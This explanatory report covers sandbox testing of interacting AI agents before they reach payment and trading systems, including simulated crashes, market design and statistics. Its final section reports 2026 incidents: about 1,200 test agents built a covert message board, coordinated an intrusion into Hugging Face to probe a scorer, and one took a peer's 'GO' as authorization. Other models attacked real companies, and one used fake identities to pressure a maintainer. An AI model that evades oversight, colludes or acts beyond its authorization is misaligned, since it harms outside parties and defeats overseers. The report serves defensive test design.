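# Sandbox testing of interacting AI agents before they connect to payment and trading systems

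## What is being tested, and why testing one agent is not enough

Sandbox testing of interacting AI agents is a way to find out what a group of agents will do with money before anyone gives them real money. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval of each step. A sandbox is a closed test environment with simulated markets, accounts and counterparties, where nothing the agents do has any effect outside. The tester lets many agents buy, sell and pay in one sandbox and looks for emergent behaviour, which is a pattern across the whole network that nobody instructed any agent to produce and that tests of single agents do not show. The method borrows from economists, who have long run laboratory markets in which they know the asset's true worth, and from software engineers,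 who test new code on a copy of the live system.

### How an agent reaches money

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the typical trading agent as a program that runs in a loop, taking in market information, storing what happened before, reasoning about a decision, placing a trade and adjusting to the outcome. Older quantitative systems mostly stopped after making a forecast. The agent's language model produces only text. Ordinary software around it turns part of that text into an instruction, such as "sell 300 shares", and sends it with a credential that proves it is authorized.

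That credential may give access to a broker's or bank's interface that lets software send instructions a person would otherwise enter on a screen. Robinhood, a US online broker, opened such an interface in May 2026. According to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*, customers link an agent of their choice through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The agent can trade only in a separate account, with money the customer has paid into it. The customer receives a notice of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood also offers the second kind of credential, a virtual card with a spending limit and optional manual approval of each purchase. The third kind is the secret key to a crypto wallet, which lets anyone who has it sign transactions that move the coins.

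A share order goes to an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell one security, ranked by price. Suppose buyers are offering to take 100 shares at $99.98, 200 at $99.95 and 500 at $99.90. A sale of 300 shares uses up the first two offers, leaving $99.90 as the best price for the next seller. A payment travels over a payment rail, the system that carries the instruction from the payer's institution to the payee's and settles the balance between them. Card networks, bank transfer schemes and blockchains are all payment rails. They differ in whether a payment can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge, while a completed crypto transfer is normally final.

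The order book also connects agents that never exchange a message, because each sale changes the price that all the other agents read.

### One seller and four hundred

Selling on bad news is sensible for one shareholder, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) shows what happens when several hundred do it at once. Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one share and fixed its fundamental value, or true worth, at $100. Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor. Ten minutes in, a false headline announced that the authorities were investigating the company's accounts. Wang and Saxena had already tested three commercial language models on this headline. Two sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, and their orders covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares.

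Under the simulation's pricing rule, a sale by one of these agents moves the price by about 12 cents. If the headline were true and the share lost 8%, selling first would save $8 a share. Even a holder who thinks the report has a one-in-twenty chance of being true expects to save 40 cents a share by selling, more than three times the 12-cent cost. Someone who tested this agent alone would see a prompt and reasonable reaction to bad news, and would pass the agent.

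With 400 such agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run, whichever of the three models made the decisions. In the run that Wang and Saxena plot, the price dropped from $100 to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The investors lost 5.2% of their holdings, although the share's underlying value had not changed.

The price falls this far because of how fast the agents sell, not just how much. Together they held 120,000 shares, but when a single seller sold the same number in the same market over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6%. Value traders, the simulated buyers who step in when the price is too low, buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. The single seller sells 200 shares a second, so the price has to fall about $2.50 before buying matches selling. Each of the 400 agents decides once every 240 seconds, so together they sell up to 500 shares a second,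 and the price has to fall about $6. The actual fall is larger because the orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and each share moves the price up to five times as far once trading turns volatile.

The figure of 400 agents applies to a thinly traded share, and a market ten times as deep takes roughly ten times as many. Making each agent better at detecting false news would not solve the problem. When Wang and Saxena made the bad news true, with a real loss of 8%, the 400 agents still pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value.

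Backtests, a standard way to evaluate a trading agent, have the same gap because they replay recorded prices, which do not move when the agent sells.

### The ways a network can fail

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers test today's AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network. The paper sorts the resulting failures by how far the agents' objectives overlap and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

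Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The set-up almost guarantees this result, but the experiment shows that a pair can fail even when each agent follows its rule correctly. In payments, two agents acting for one household might both pay the electricity bill, or each might leave it to the other.

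Conflict arises between agents with different objectives. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome where an alternative would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Exhausting a common resource counts, even without hostility. Collusion is the reverse case, in which agents cooperate where the rest of us want them to compete, as in a market.

Testers of payment and trading agents need a more detailed list of failures. Collusion in a market is conduct that keeps sellers' or traders' profits above the competitive level, and it is tacit if they do it without an agreement. Herding means that many agents take the same action at about the same time because they share models, prompts or information; the 400 sales are an example. In a run, agents withdraw from a shared fund because latecomers may find it empty, and each withdrawal gives the next agent more reason to hurry. Prices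 can collapse when many agents sell at once or, in a market for goods, when sellers' agents undercut one another until no seller covers its costs. Fraud spreads when an agent acts on a false invoice or a planted instruction and passes it on. Agents can also break a rule together that none of them breaks alone, for instance when ten payments are each under a reporting limit but their total exceeds it.

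Some of these fit the three-way division easily. A run is a conflict, and joint rule-breaking is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' wide sense. Crashes fit badly. Hammond and colleagues list the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden plunge and rebound in US share prices, under two of the seven "risk factors" that can lead to failure (network effects and destabilising dynamics), but under none of their three failure modes. The simulated crash suggests why. The buyers at $91 gained what the 400 investors lost, so in money terms no other outcome would have suited everyone better. The crash is a conflict only if one counts the 400 investors and leaves out the buyers. A tester therefore has to decide whose losses count before the test begins.

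The remaining risk factors are information asymmetries, selection pressures, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that the group has but no single member has) and multi-agent security. The risk factors are probably more useful to testers than the three failure modes, because most of them involve something a tester can vary, such as who knows what, who is connected to whom, and which agents survive from one round to the next.

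### A closed test and a live market

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) provide terms for describing how a test differs from a live system. They call any set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". This is broader than a tester's sandbox because it includes live markets. Such an economy can be intentional, if someone designed it, or emergent, if it arose without a design. Its boundary can be permeable or impermeable, depending on how much events on each side affect the other.

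The tester's sandbox is intentional and as impermeable as the tester can make it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an emergent, fully permeable agent economy is in practice the same as AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. They expect this to happen unless someone intervenes, and warn that a crash among agents could then spread to everyone else's markets. They also think it likely that high-risk sectors will require a first test in an impermeable sandbox, while low-risk sectors may not. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so these predictions rest on argument alone.

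Two of their points affect test design. First, permeability runs in both directions, and a tester can treat each direction differently, for example by letting live prices in while blocking outgoing orders. Second, permeability in a live economy is a collective property that no single participant controls. A broker can seal its own test completely, but after launch it cannot decide how many agents at other firms will sell in response to the same headline.

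The separate account at Robinhood is only a partial boundary. It limits the customer's losses to the money they have paid in, but it does not limit how the agent's orders affect the price for everyone else.

### How far agents are already connected

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents at work as still relatively rare. Robinhood (2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts between May and late September 2026, about half of one percent of the 28.9 million funded customers it counted at the end of October. According to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026), the company also reported nearly 30 million tool queries a day from these agents. That is about 200 per account, but a query can be as minor as looking up a price, so the figure measures activity and is a poor guide to the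 number of trades. These figures all come from Robinhood, which has a product to sell, and some of the opened accounts may be inactive.

The more important change came at the end of September, when Robinhood built agents into its app that can trade around the clock. Until then, customers had to bring their own agent. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. With two suppliers and millions of eligible users, many agents will share a model, which is one of the conditions for herding. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough to crash their simulated market even at five times the original depth, would be about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. The comparison assumes that all 1,500 trade the same stock on one model's decisions, which is unlikely on an ordinary day but more plausible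 when there is frightening news.

Other firms are following. The crypto exchange Coinbase brought trading to ChatGPT in November, according to Benzinga's *Coinbase Brings Trading to ChatGPT. Is Robinhood Facing a New Rival?* (2026).

There is little evidence on how well finance firms have prepared. Wang and Saxena note a public warning from the Bank of England and cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells compliance software. According to the survey, 72% of banks had no kill switches for AI models or no procedures for reporting failures. A kill switch immediately stops an agent or group of agents and cancels their open orders or payments. The survey comes from a vendor, covers AI models in general, and combines two different gaps in one figure. It gives some reason to doubt that banks could quickly stop a misbehaving group of agents, but it doesn't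 show how many banks use agents.

### A broker with a decision to make

A broker, for example, might want to let its customers' agents trade shares and pay bills. Each customer funds a separate account. The agent places share orders through the broker's interface and pays bills by virtual card or bank transfer, up to a monthly limit. Customers choose between two language models, and most agents read the same news feed. Uninvested cash sits in a shared fund, from which any agent can withdraw without notice. Some bills come from suppliers whose own agents quote the prices.

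Every one of these agents has passed its individual tests: it follows instructions, keeps to its limits and refuses an obvious scam. The broker must decide whether to connect several thousand of them. The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Design the test market, and choose the comparisons that will separate the agents' effect from what the market would have done without them.
2. Close the network, so that no agent in the test holds a working credential or a path to a real account.
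3. Run the agents together and look for price-fixing, herding and crashes, runs on the shared fund, and fraud or collapsing prices among the suppliers.
4. Judge which of the results would carry over to a real market, with its greater depth and its human traders.
5. Build the safeguards for payments and for trading, above all hard limits, which are caps on position, loss or spending that ordinary code enforces outside the language model.
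6. Connect in stages, beginning with shadow mode, in which agents see live data and record what they would do but send no order or payment, and fix in advance the conditions for stopping.

Most testers will go through the list more than once. If a crash occurs in the third step, they can find out whether the agents or the market's design caused it by going back to the first step and changing one of the two.

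## Designing the test market and the comparisons

The broker first has to build a market for its agents to trade in. Any part of the design can change the result, from the way prices form to how much the agents remember. The tester should copy the features that matter in the live system and keep the rest simple.

### How prices form

A market's rules determine who names a price, who responds, and when a trade happens. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much these rules matter by changing them while keeping the agents the same. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, and each of them could trade one unit per period. The good was worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers, and it cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible joint gain is 120, reached when the three buyers who value the good most trade with the three sellers who have the lowest costs. The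 competitive price range is 65 to 70, where exactly three buyers and three sellers are willing to trade.

Each agent knew only its own value or cost and the history of earlier periods. Chupilkin tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and ran ten markets of five periods for each model under each rule.

| Rule | How a trade happens | Share of possible gain | Trades per period (best: 3) |
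|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All submit sealed offers; software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept a standing offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices; each buyer accepts one or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices; each seller accepts one or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 |
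| Bargaining | Software pairs agents at random; each side makes one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The side that posted prices got the smaller share of the gain from trade. Buyers took 83.7% of it when sellers posted prices and only 14.3% when buyers did. A tester who compared prices from a posted-offer market with prices from an auction could therefore mistake an effect of the rules for an effect of the agents. Bargaining produced the prices closest to the competitive range but lost the most gain because many pairs never agreed, a loss that prices alone would not have shown.

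The rules also changed which model looked best. Gemini achieved 100% of the possible gain in the call market and 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet achieved 63.8% and 81.4%. Each figure comes from ten small markets with a single set of values and costs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the reversal is large enough to show that a broker should compare models under the rules the models will face.

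For the broker, posted prices suit the suppliers who quote for bills, and bargaining suits two agents settling a disputed invoice. Share trading calls for a double auction, since that is how an exchange's order book works. The drawback is that many details of a double auction can affect the outcome, such as who arrives first and how long an offer stands.

The values and costs need as much care as the rules. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) gave all five sellers a value of $80 and all five buyers a value of $100, and took the midpoint of $90 as the competitive price. But with five willing traders on each side, any price between $80 and $100 clears that market, so a price of $95 is weak evidence of collusion. Staggered values like Chupilkin's give a narrower range of competitive prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also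 makes the buyers' values mirror the sellers', so the market treats both sides alike and any difference between them must come from the model.

### A minimal market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, do without an order book. In each round the agents submit the number of shares they want to buy or sell, and a simulated dealer fills the orders at a small spread around the current price. The software then sets the next price:

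new price = old price + impact factor × (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ number of agents

Suppose there are ten agents, the impact factor is 2 and the price is $100, but good news has just raised the fundamental value to $110. In the first round six agents buy 4 shares each, two sell 2 shares each, and two do nothing. Net orders are 24 − 4 = 20 shares, so the price rises by 2 × 20 ÷ 10 = $4, to $104. In the second round the share still looks cheap and its price is rising, so eight agents buy 5 shares each and two do nothing. Net orders are now 40 shares and the price rises by $8, to $112.

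The tracking error, the average distance between the market price and the fundamental value, is $4 over these two rounds ($6 after the first and $2 after the second). The price also overshot by $2, although every purchase was reasonable at the price the buyer saw.

The formula takes little compute and is easy to check, but it divides by the number of agents. If 400 agents sell 300 shares each, the price falls by the same amount as it would if the only agent in a market sold 300. The formula can therefore show what happens as language-model agents replace other traders, which is how Ross and colleagues used it, but not how many agents a market can handle. To find a threshold like the 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, the tester has to divide by a number that represents the market's depth and stays fixed as agents join.

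The formula also fills every order in full, even in a crash, when real dealers pull back. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) models this withdrawal with a full order book. Its market maker, a dealer who constantly offers both to buy and to sell, cuts its offers to as little as a quarter of their normal size when prices fall. The tester can switch on such mechanisms in stages, first the lasting price impact of a large sale, then the dealer's withdrawal, then forced sales by traders who have borrowed too much. Comparing the stages can show which mechanism turns a shock into a crash. The tester should also check for less obvious features of the simulation that make a crash more likely. In *CrashGym*, the dealer also shrinks its offers on schedule at the moment of the shock, from 400 lots at each price to between 24 and 56, so the market becomes fragile whatever the agents do.

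More detail does not always make a test more useful. Lu and colleagues asked a language-model agent to choose between two ways of limiting a coming crash, and measured how much worse its choice was than the better option. When the agent could experiment in a test market first, this loss fell from an average of 8.9 units to 3.8 over 24 simulated markets. The 95% interval for the improvement is wide, from 1.0 to 9.5, and the record is complete for only one model. Adding traders with evolving strategies had no established further benefit.

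### Who trades

Running every agent on one model is the harshest test of what shared habits can do. A mixture is closer to the broker's customers, who choose between two models, but one model's agents can still place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets of 15 agents, with five agents on each of three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). When a company announced layoffs in factual terms, the Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders. When a longer version of the announcement spelled out consequences and described other traders' reactions, they placed 57.4%, all of them purchases. With the same mix of models but a change in which agents chose to trade, the market swung from 54 net sell orders to 55 net buy orders over 30 runs.

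In a separate test with news of a share issue, agents in all-Mistral markets only bought and agents in all-Qwen markets only sold, in every run. Only 4 of 30 mixed markets were as one-sided. These are small models, and their particular tendencies to buy or sell will not carry over to the broker's two models. The broker should still test each model alone as well as in the expected mix, and count how many of each model's orders reach the market.

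Scripted traders take the other side of the agents' trades by following fixed rules, which can be very simple. In *KineticSim* (2026), noise traders place random orders, momentum traders buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and market makers only post offers and wait. Lu and colleagues add a trader who buys in proportion to how far the price is below the fundamental value. Without such a trader, nothing pulls the price back toward that value, and almost any test will end in a crash or a bubble.

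Scripts also cost almost nothing to run. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) reports 500 runs with 100 rule-based traders each, which would be expensive if a language model made every decision. A tester can use scripts to search for dangerous market conditions, then spend the language-model budget on those conditions.

Human participants are the most realistic counterparties, but they are slow and expensive. A tester can often copy the design of an old laboratory market instead and compare the agents with the people who took part in the original. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, for example, copies a market design from 1962.

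### Messages and news

Agents without a message channel can coordinate only through prices or shared habits, which is the right setting for testing share trading through a broker. With a public channel, everyone on one side of the market can read every message. Agrawal and colleagues let each seller send one message per round to all the other sellers. They did not suggest that sellers use the channel to fix prices, but they expected its mere presence to nudge capable models towards doing so. A tester should therefore include a public channel if the live agents will have one, or as a deliberate worst case. Private messages let two agents make a deal that the others cannot see. These messages are the hardest to analyse, but they belong in a test of suppliers' agents that can email one another.

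The tester also chooses what form the messages take. Free text is realistic but has to be interpreted; Agrawal and colleagues used another language model to score the sellers' written reasoning for signs of coordination. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) proposes a public channel in which a seller can only announce that it will be truthful, deceptive or a loss-leader, or stay silent. Sellers are not bound by their announcements, and the tester can simply count how often they follow them.

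A tester can give all the agents the same news or give each agent different news. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same eight pieces of market commentary each round, so any error the commentary caused affected all the agents at once. Repeating the runs with a different selection for each agent would show how much of a pattern comes from the shared commentary. The tester also needs more than one wording of each news item. Li and Bandyopadhyay tested six further events in two independently written versions, and for three of the six events, the models that gained a larger share of the orders differed between versions.

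### Speed, memory and length

The simplest design has all agents decide at once, so none can react to another until the next round. This suppresses runs and panics, which grow as each agent reacts to what the last one did. Taking turns allows such reactions, but the order has to be random, or the same agent always exits first. A simulated clock takes more work, but it is necessary where speed causes the harm, as in Wang and Saxena's crash, where the agents sold faster than buyers could absorb the sales. The broker can measure how long its own agents take to respond and put that delay into the simulation.

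Memory matters most for collusion, because an agent can only reward or punish others for what it remembers. Agrawal and colleagues ran 30 rounds and let each agent save one note per round and rewrite a strategy document. In the runs without messages, sellers' asking prices were above the competitive level only during the first ten rounds, so a ten-round test would have made high prices look lasting. The early prices were also partly due to the set-up, because the experimenters had generated opening asks of $95 to $100 themselves. It is safer to exclude the opening rounds from the analysis and run the test until prices settle. Tests for crashes can be shorter, because a crash can be over in minutes.

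### What to log

Chupilkin kept the models' raw text, the action that the software extracted from it, all prices and histories, and the random seeds. The raw text is essential because software often repairs mistakes. In Chupilkin's markets, it lowered any bid above the buyer's value to that value and counted unreadable replies as passes. These repairs keep the market running, but overbidding is a result worth reporting when the agent is meant for a live system.

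Lu and colleagues log every order that the exchange accepts, rejects, fills or cancels, and a separate program can rebuild the whole market from this log. Someone judging another firm's test can use such a log to check the result without rerunning the models.

The record should also include trading costs and the rules for filling orders. Of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested agents in backtests, simulations or live trading, only 47 reported explicit trading costs, and only 47 reported how orders were executed.

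### Comparison runs

A crash in the full network may have a cause other than the network itself, so the tester has to remove one possible cause at a time and rerun the market.

| Comparison run | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| One agent alone, among scripted traders | If the agent misbehaves here too, the fault is in the agent or its prompt |
| Scripted traders only | If the market still crashes, its design is at fault |
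| Message channel cut | If the pattern survives, the agents do not need messages to produce it |
| Messages shuffled, so that agents receive real messages from other rounds or runs | If the pattern survives, what the messages say about the current market is not the cause |
| One agent replaced by a script or another model | If the pattern disappears, it depended on that agent |

A pattern is emergent if it appears in the full network, does not appear with one agent alone or with scripts only, and was not requested in any prompt. The other comparisons help explain the pattern. Cutting the channel removes both the information in the messages and the nudge that having a channel gives the agents. Shuffling the messages removes most of the information but keeps the nudge, so using both runs helps separate the two effects.

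The tester learns most by replacing each agent in turn. If the suppliers' prices fall back to normal whichever agent is replaced, the scheme depends on all of the agents. If prices fall only when one agent is replaced, that agent was probably leading the scheme, and limiting it may be enough.

### Coordination or coincidence

These runs cannot always distinguish agents that adjust to one another from agents that react alike to the same signal. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) developed a statistical test to tell the two apart and tried it on a guessing game.

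Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see one another's guesses or know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 137. If all ten agents reason identically, the total is always a multiple of ten, so the group can swing between 130 and 140 forever. It succeeds only if the agents' guesses differ, for example if three guess 13 and seven guess 14.

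Riedl's main measure uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

S = I(group's error now; group's error next round) − sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; group's error next round)

A positive S means that the group's behaviour carries information about its future beyond what the agents provide individually, which Riedl calls synergy. Because the calculation subtracts information shared by all ten agents ten times, S can be negative even when there is synergy. A second measure estimates how much two agents' current guesses reveal together, but not separately, about what the two will do next.

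Short records give positive scores by chance, so Riedl recalculates each score on scrambled copies of the data and counts only the amount by which the original score exceeds the scrambled ones. One method swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group total the same but removes any stable roles. Another shuffles short blocks of rounds, which disrupts the way agents adjust to one another over time. As a further check, Riedl scripts an agent that always guesses the midpoint of the remaining range, and removes from the data whatever a group of such agents would have done.

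Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts: plain instructions, instructions with an invented personality for each agent, and personalities plus a request to think about what the other agents might do. On the main measure, scores were higher than those from scrambled data under all three prompts. This evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce.

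The choice of baseline also affects which prompts appear to produce synergy. In one check of the pair measure, only the third prompt showed synergy after Riedl removed the scripted agents' behaviour from the data. When he removed a simple time trend instead, only the first two showed it. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between prompts, so a change in measured coordination does not necessarily change the outcome.

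In a market, a tester could treat each agent's net orders as its guess and the gap between price and fundamental value as the group's error. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it shows synergy, though they grant that no single way of calculating synergy is best for every purpose. That is a good standard for claims about teamwork, but it is too narrow for financial testing. Identical agents supply the same information many times over, so four hundred agents that all sell on the same headline could fail the synergy test and still crash the market. The comparison runs are a better guide to herding.

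### How many runs

Suppose the broker's test ends without a single crash. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With five clean runs the bound is 45%, so a network that crashes almost half the time could still have passed. Ten clean runs lower it to 26%, 50 runs to 6%, and 300 runs to 1%. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

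Ross and colleagues used three to five runs per setting. That is enough to see a large change in average tracking error, but not to learn much about rare failures. Even for averages, ten runs per setting can be too few. Agrawal and colleagues held ten sessions with the sellers' message channel and ten without. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages (95% interval $88.06 to $92.87) and $87.71 without (95% interval $86.18 to $89.69). The intervals overlap, so the effect on trade prices remains uncertain.

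The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test. Three hundred clean runs with one headline are weak evidence about other headlines, and when the model is updated, the count of clean runs has to restart from zero.

Adding agents to a run does not add observations. The agents see the same price and react to one another's orders, so 400 agents that sell in one crash are one observation of a crash. By the arithmetic behind what Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, 400 decisions with an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. Li and Bandyopadhyay therefore treat the whole run as the unit in their paired tests, and Chupilkin calculates error margins by resampling whole markets. A tester who treats each agent or trade as a separate observation will report far more certainty than the data support. Runs must also be independent of one another,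 and they are not if agents carry memories from one run to the next.

### Paired seeds

A seed is the number that fixes the random events of a simulation run, such as the noise traders' orders and the sequence in which agents act. With paired seeds, the tester runs two settings on the same seed and compares the results. Suppose the price falls by 9%, 4% and 7% in three runs with the message channel open, and by 7%, 2% and 5% on the same seeds with the channel closed. The fall is two percentage points larger with messages in every pair, but the results would look inconclusive if the tester compared them as two separate groups, because their ranges overlap.

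Pairing can break without anyone noticing. Most software draws random numbers from one sequence, so if an agent in one setting triggers an extra draw, every later event differs between the two runs. Lu and colleagues avoid this by calculating each random number from the seed, the time step and the trader it belongs to. A noise trader then places the same order at step 40 in both settings, whatever the other traders have done.

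The seed does not normally fix what the language model writes. In their first experiments, Li and Bandyopadhyay fixed the starting conditions and the order of play but not the models' own randomness, so two runs with the same seed and setting could differ. In a later study, they fixed and recorded the models' seeds as well. A commercial provider may not let the tester fix the model's seed, and it can change the model between runs. The tester can measure the remaining noise by running the same setting twice on each seed, and should trust only differences between settings that are clearly larger than this noise.

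Large effects are still easy to see. In the layoff experiment, Mistral agents traded more under the longer announcement in 28 of 30 pairs and the same amount in the other two. If the wording made no difference, the chance of all 28 changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²⁸, or about 7 in a billion. Li and Bandyopadhyay used 1,500 pairs for each of the six later events, in which both versions stated the same facts and one only added a favourable and an unfavourable comment.

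## Keeping the test network closed

A tester runs agents together to see whether they misbehave, so the network has to be closed before the first run. If it leaks, a simulated fraud can become a real one. A leak also spoils the results. Cutting the agents' message channel proves nothing if they have another one the tester doesn't know about, and runs are not independent if an agent in one run can leave notes for an agent in the next. Both problems occurred in 2026, when agents under test at several leading developers reached real systems. Those tests measured hacking skill and did not involve markets, but they are the best available evidence of how test networks fail.

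### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known security flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate sandboxes, with no internet access and no approved way to contact one another. They shared one service, an internal store from which they could install software.

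METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent two researchers to OpenAI with a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what had happened. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the shared store. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board and posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. One of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July agents broke into the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack.

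The agents divided the work without being told to organise. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to other agents. The agents settled on words for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. Some risked failing their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

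The board also changed what individual agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that rejected unauthorized harm to a real company in its written reasoning. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and carried on. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. Testing a single agent would have missed these interactions.

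The unauthorized communication fits the definition of emergent behaviour, though OpenAI believes it began as a generalisation from training some models to work in teams through approved tools. A tester therefore can't rely on the lack of a message channel to keep agents from communicating.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce a flag for any task, but some had read the benchmark's paper and reasoned that the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, lists getting solutions to specific tasks among the agents' less common reasons for joining. The attack was pointless because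 OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag.

The pressure to cheat came largely from tasks the agents could not complete. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A financial tester can accidentally create the same pressure by setting a profit target that cannot be reached in the simulated market or a bill larger than the account balance, so every task needs either a legitimate solution or an explicit option to give up.

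The evidence on what the agents did is fairly strong, but OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so claims about them depend on OpenAI's own account. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

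### Open by mistake, or open on purpose

OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, but in most of the other cases there was none. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

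The models therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. In four runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company and continued after recognising in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model also broke into a company, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into this progression, since the three models had different tasks.

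Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's incident to a configuration error as well. According to Fortune (2026), Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw at another company. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into other systems with credentials it found in public repositories. Google says Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

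The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on because its agents needed to download tools and it wanted to see what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, which was used in only about a third of the runs, took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One agent also left accounts and files online that agents in later runs found and used, so the 10 runs are not independent.

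AISI points out that no agent escaped, because the network was open by design. A better technical check would have revealed the open connection in Irregular's environments, but AISI already knew its own network was open. It had accepted the risk of internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider soon enough. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time.

A broker's own agents are unlikely to behave as badly, because these agents had instructions to break into something and the testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could drop more than 100-fold under the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. But the job of an agent in a financial test is to move money, so with one live credential it can do damage by placing an ordinary order, without any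 hacking skill.

### What a financial sandbox needs

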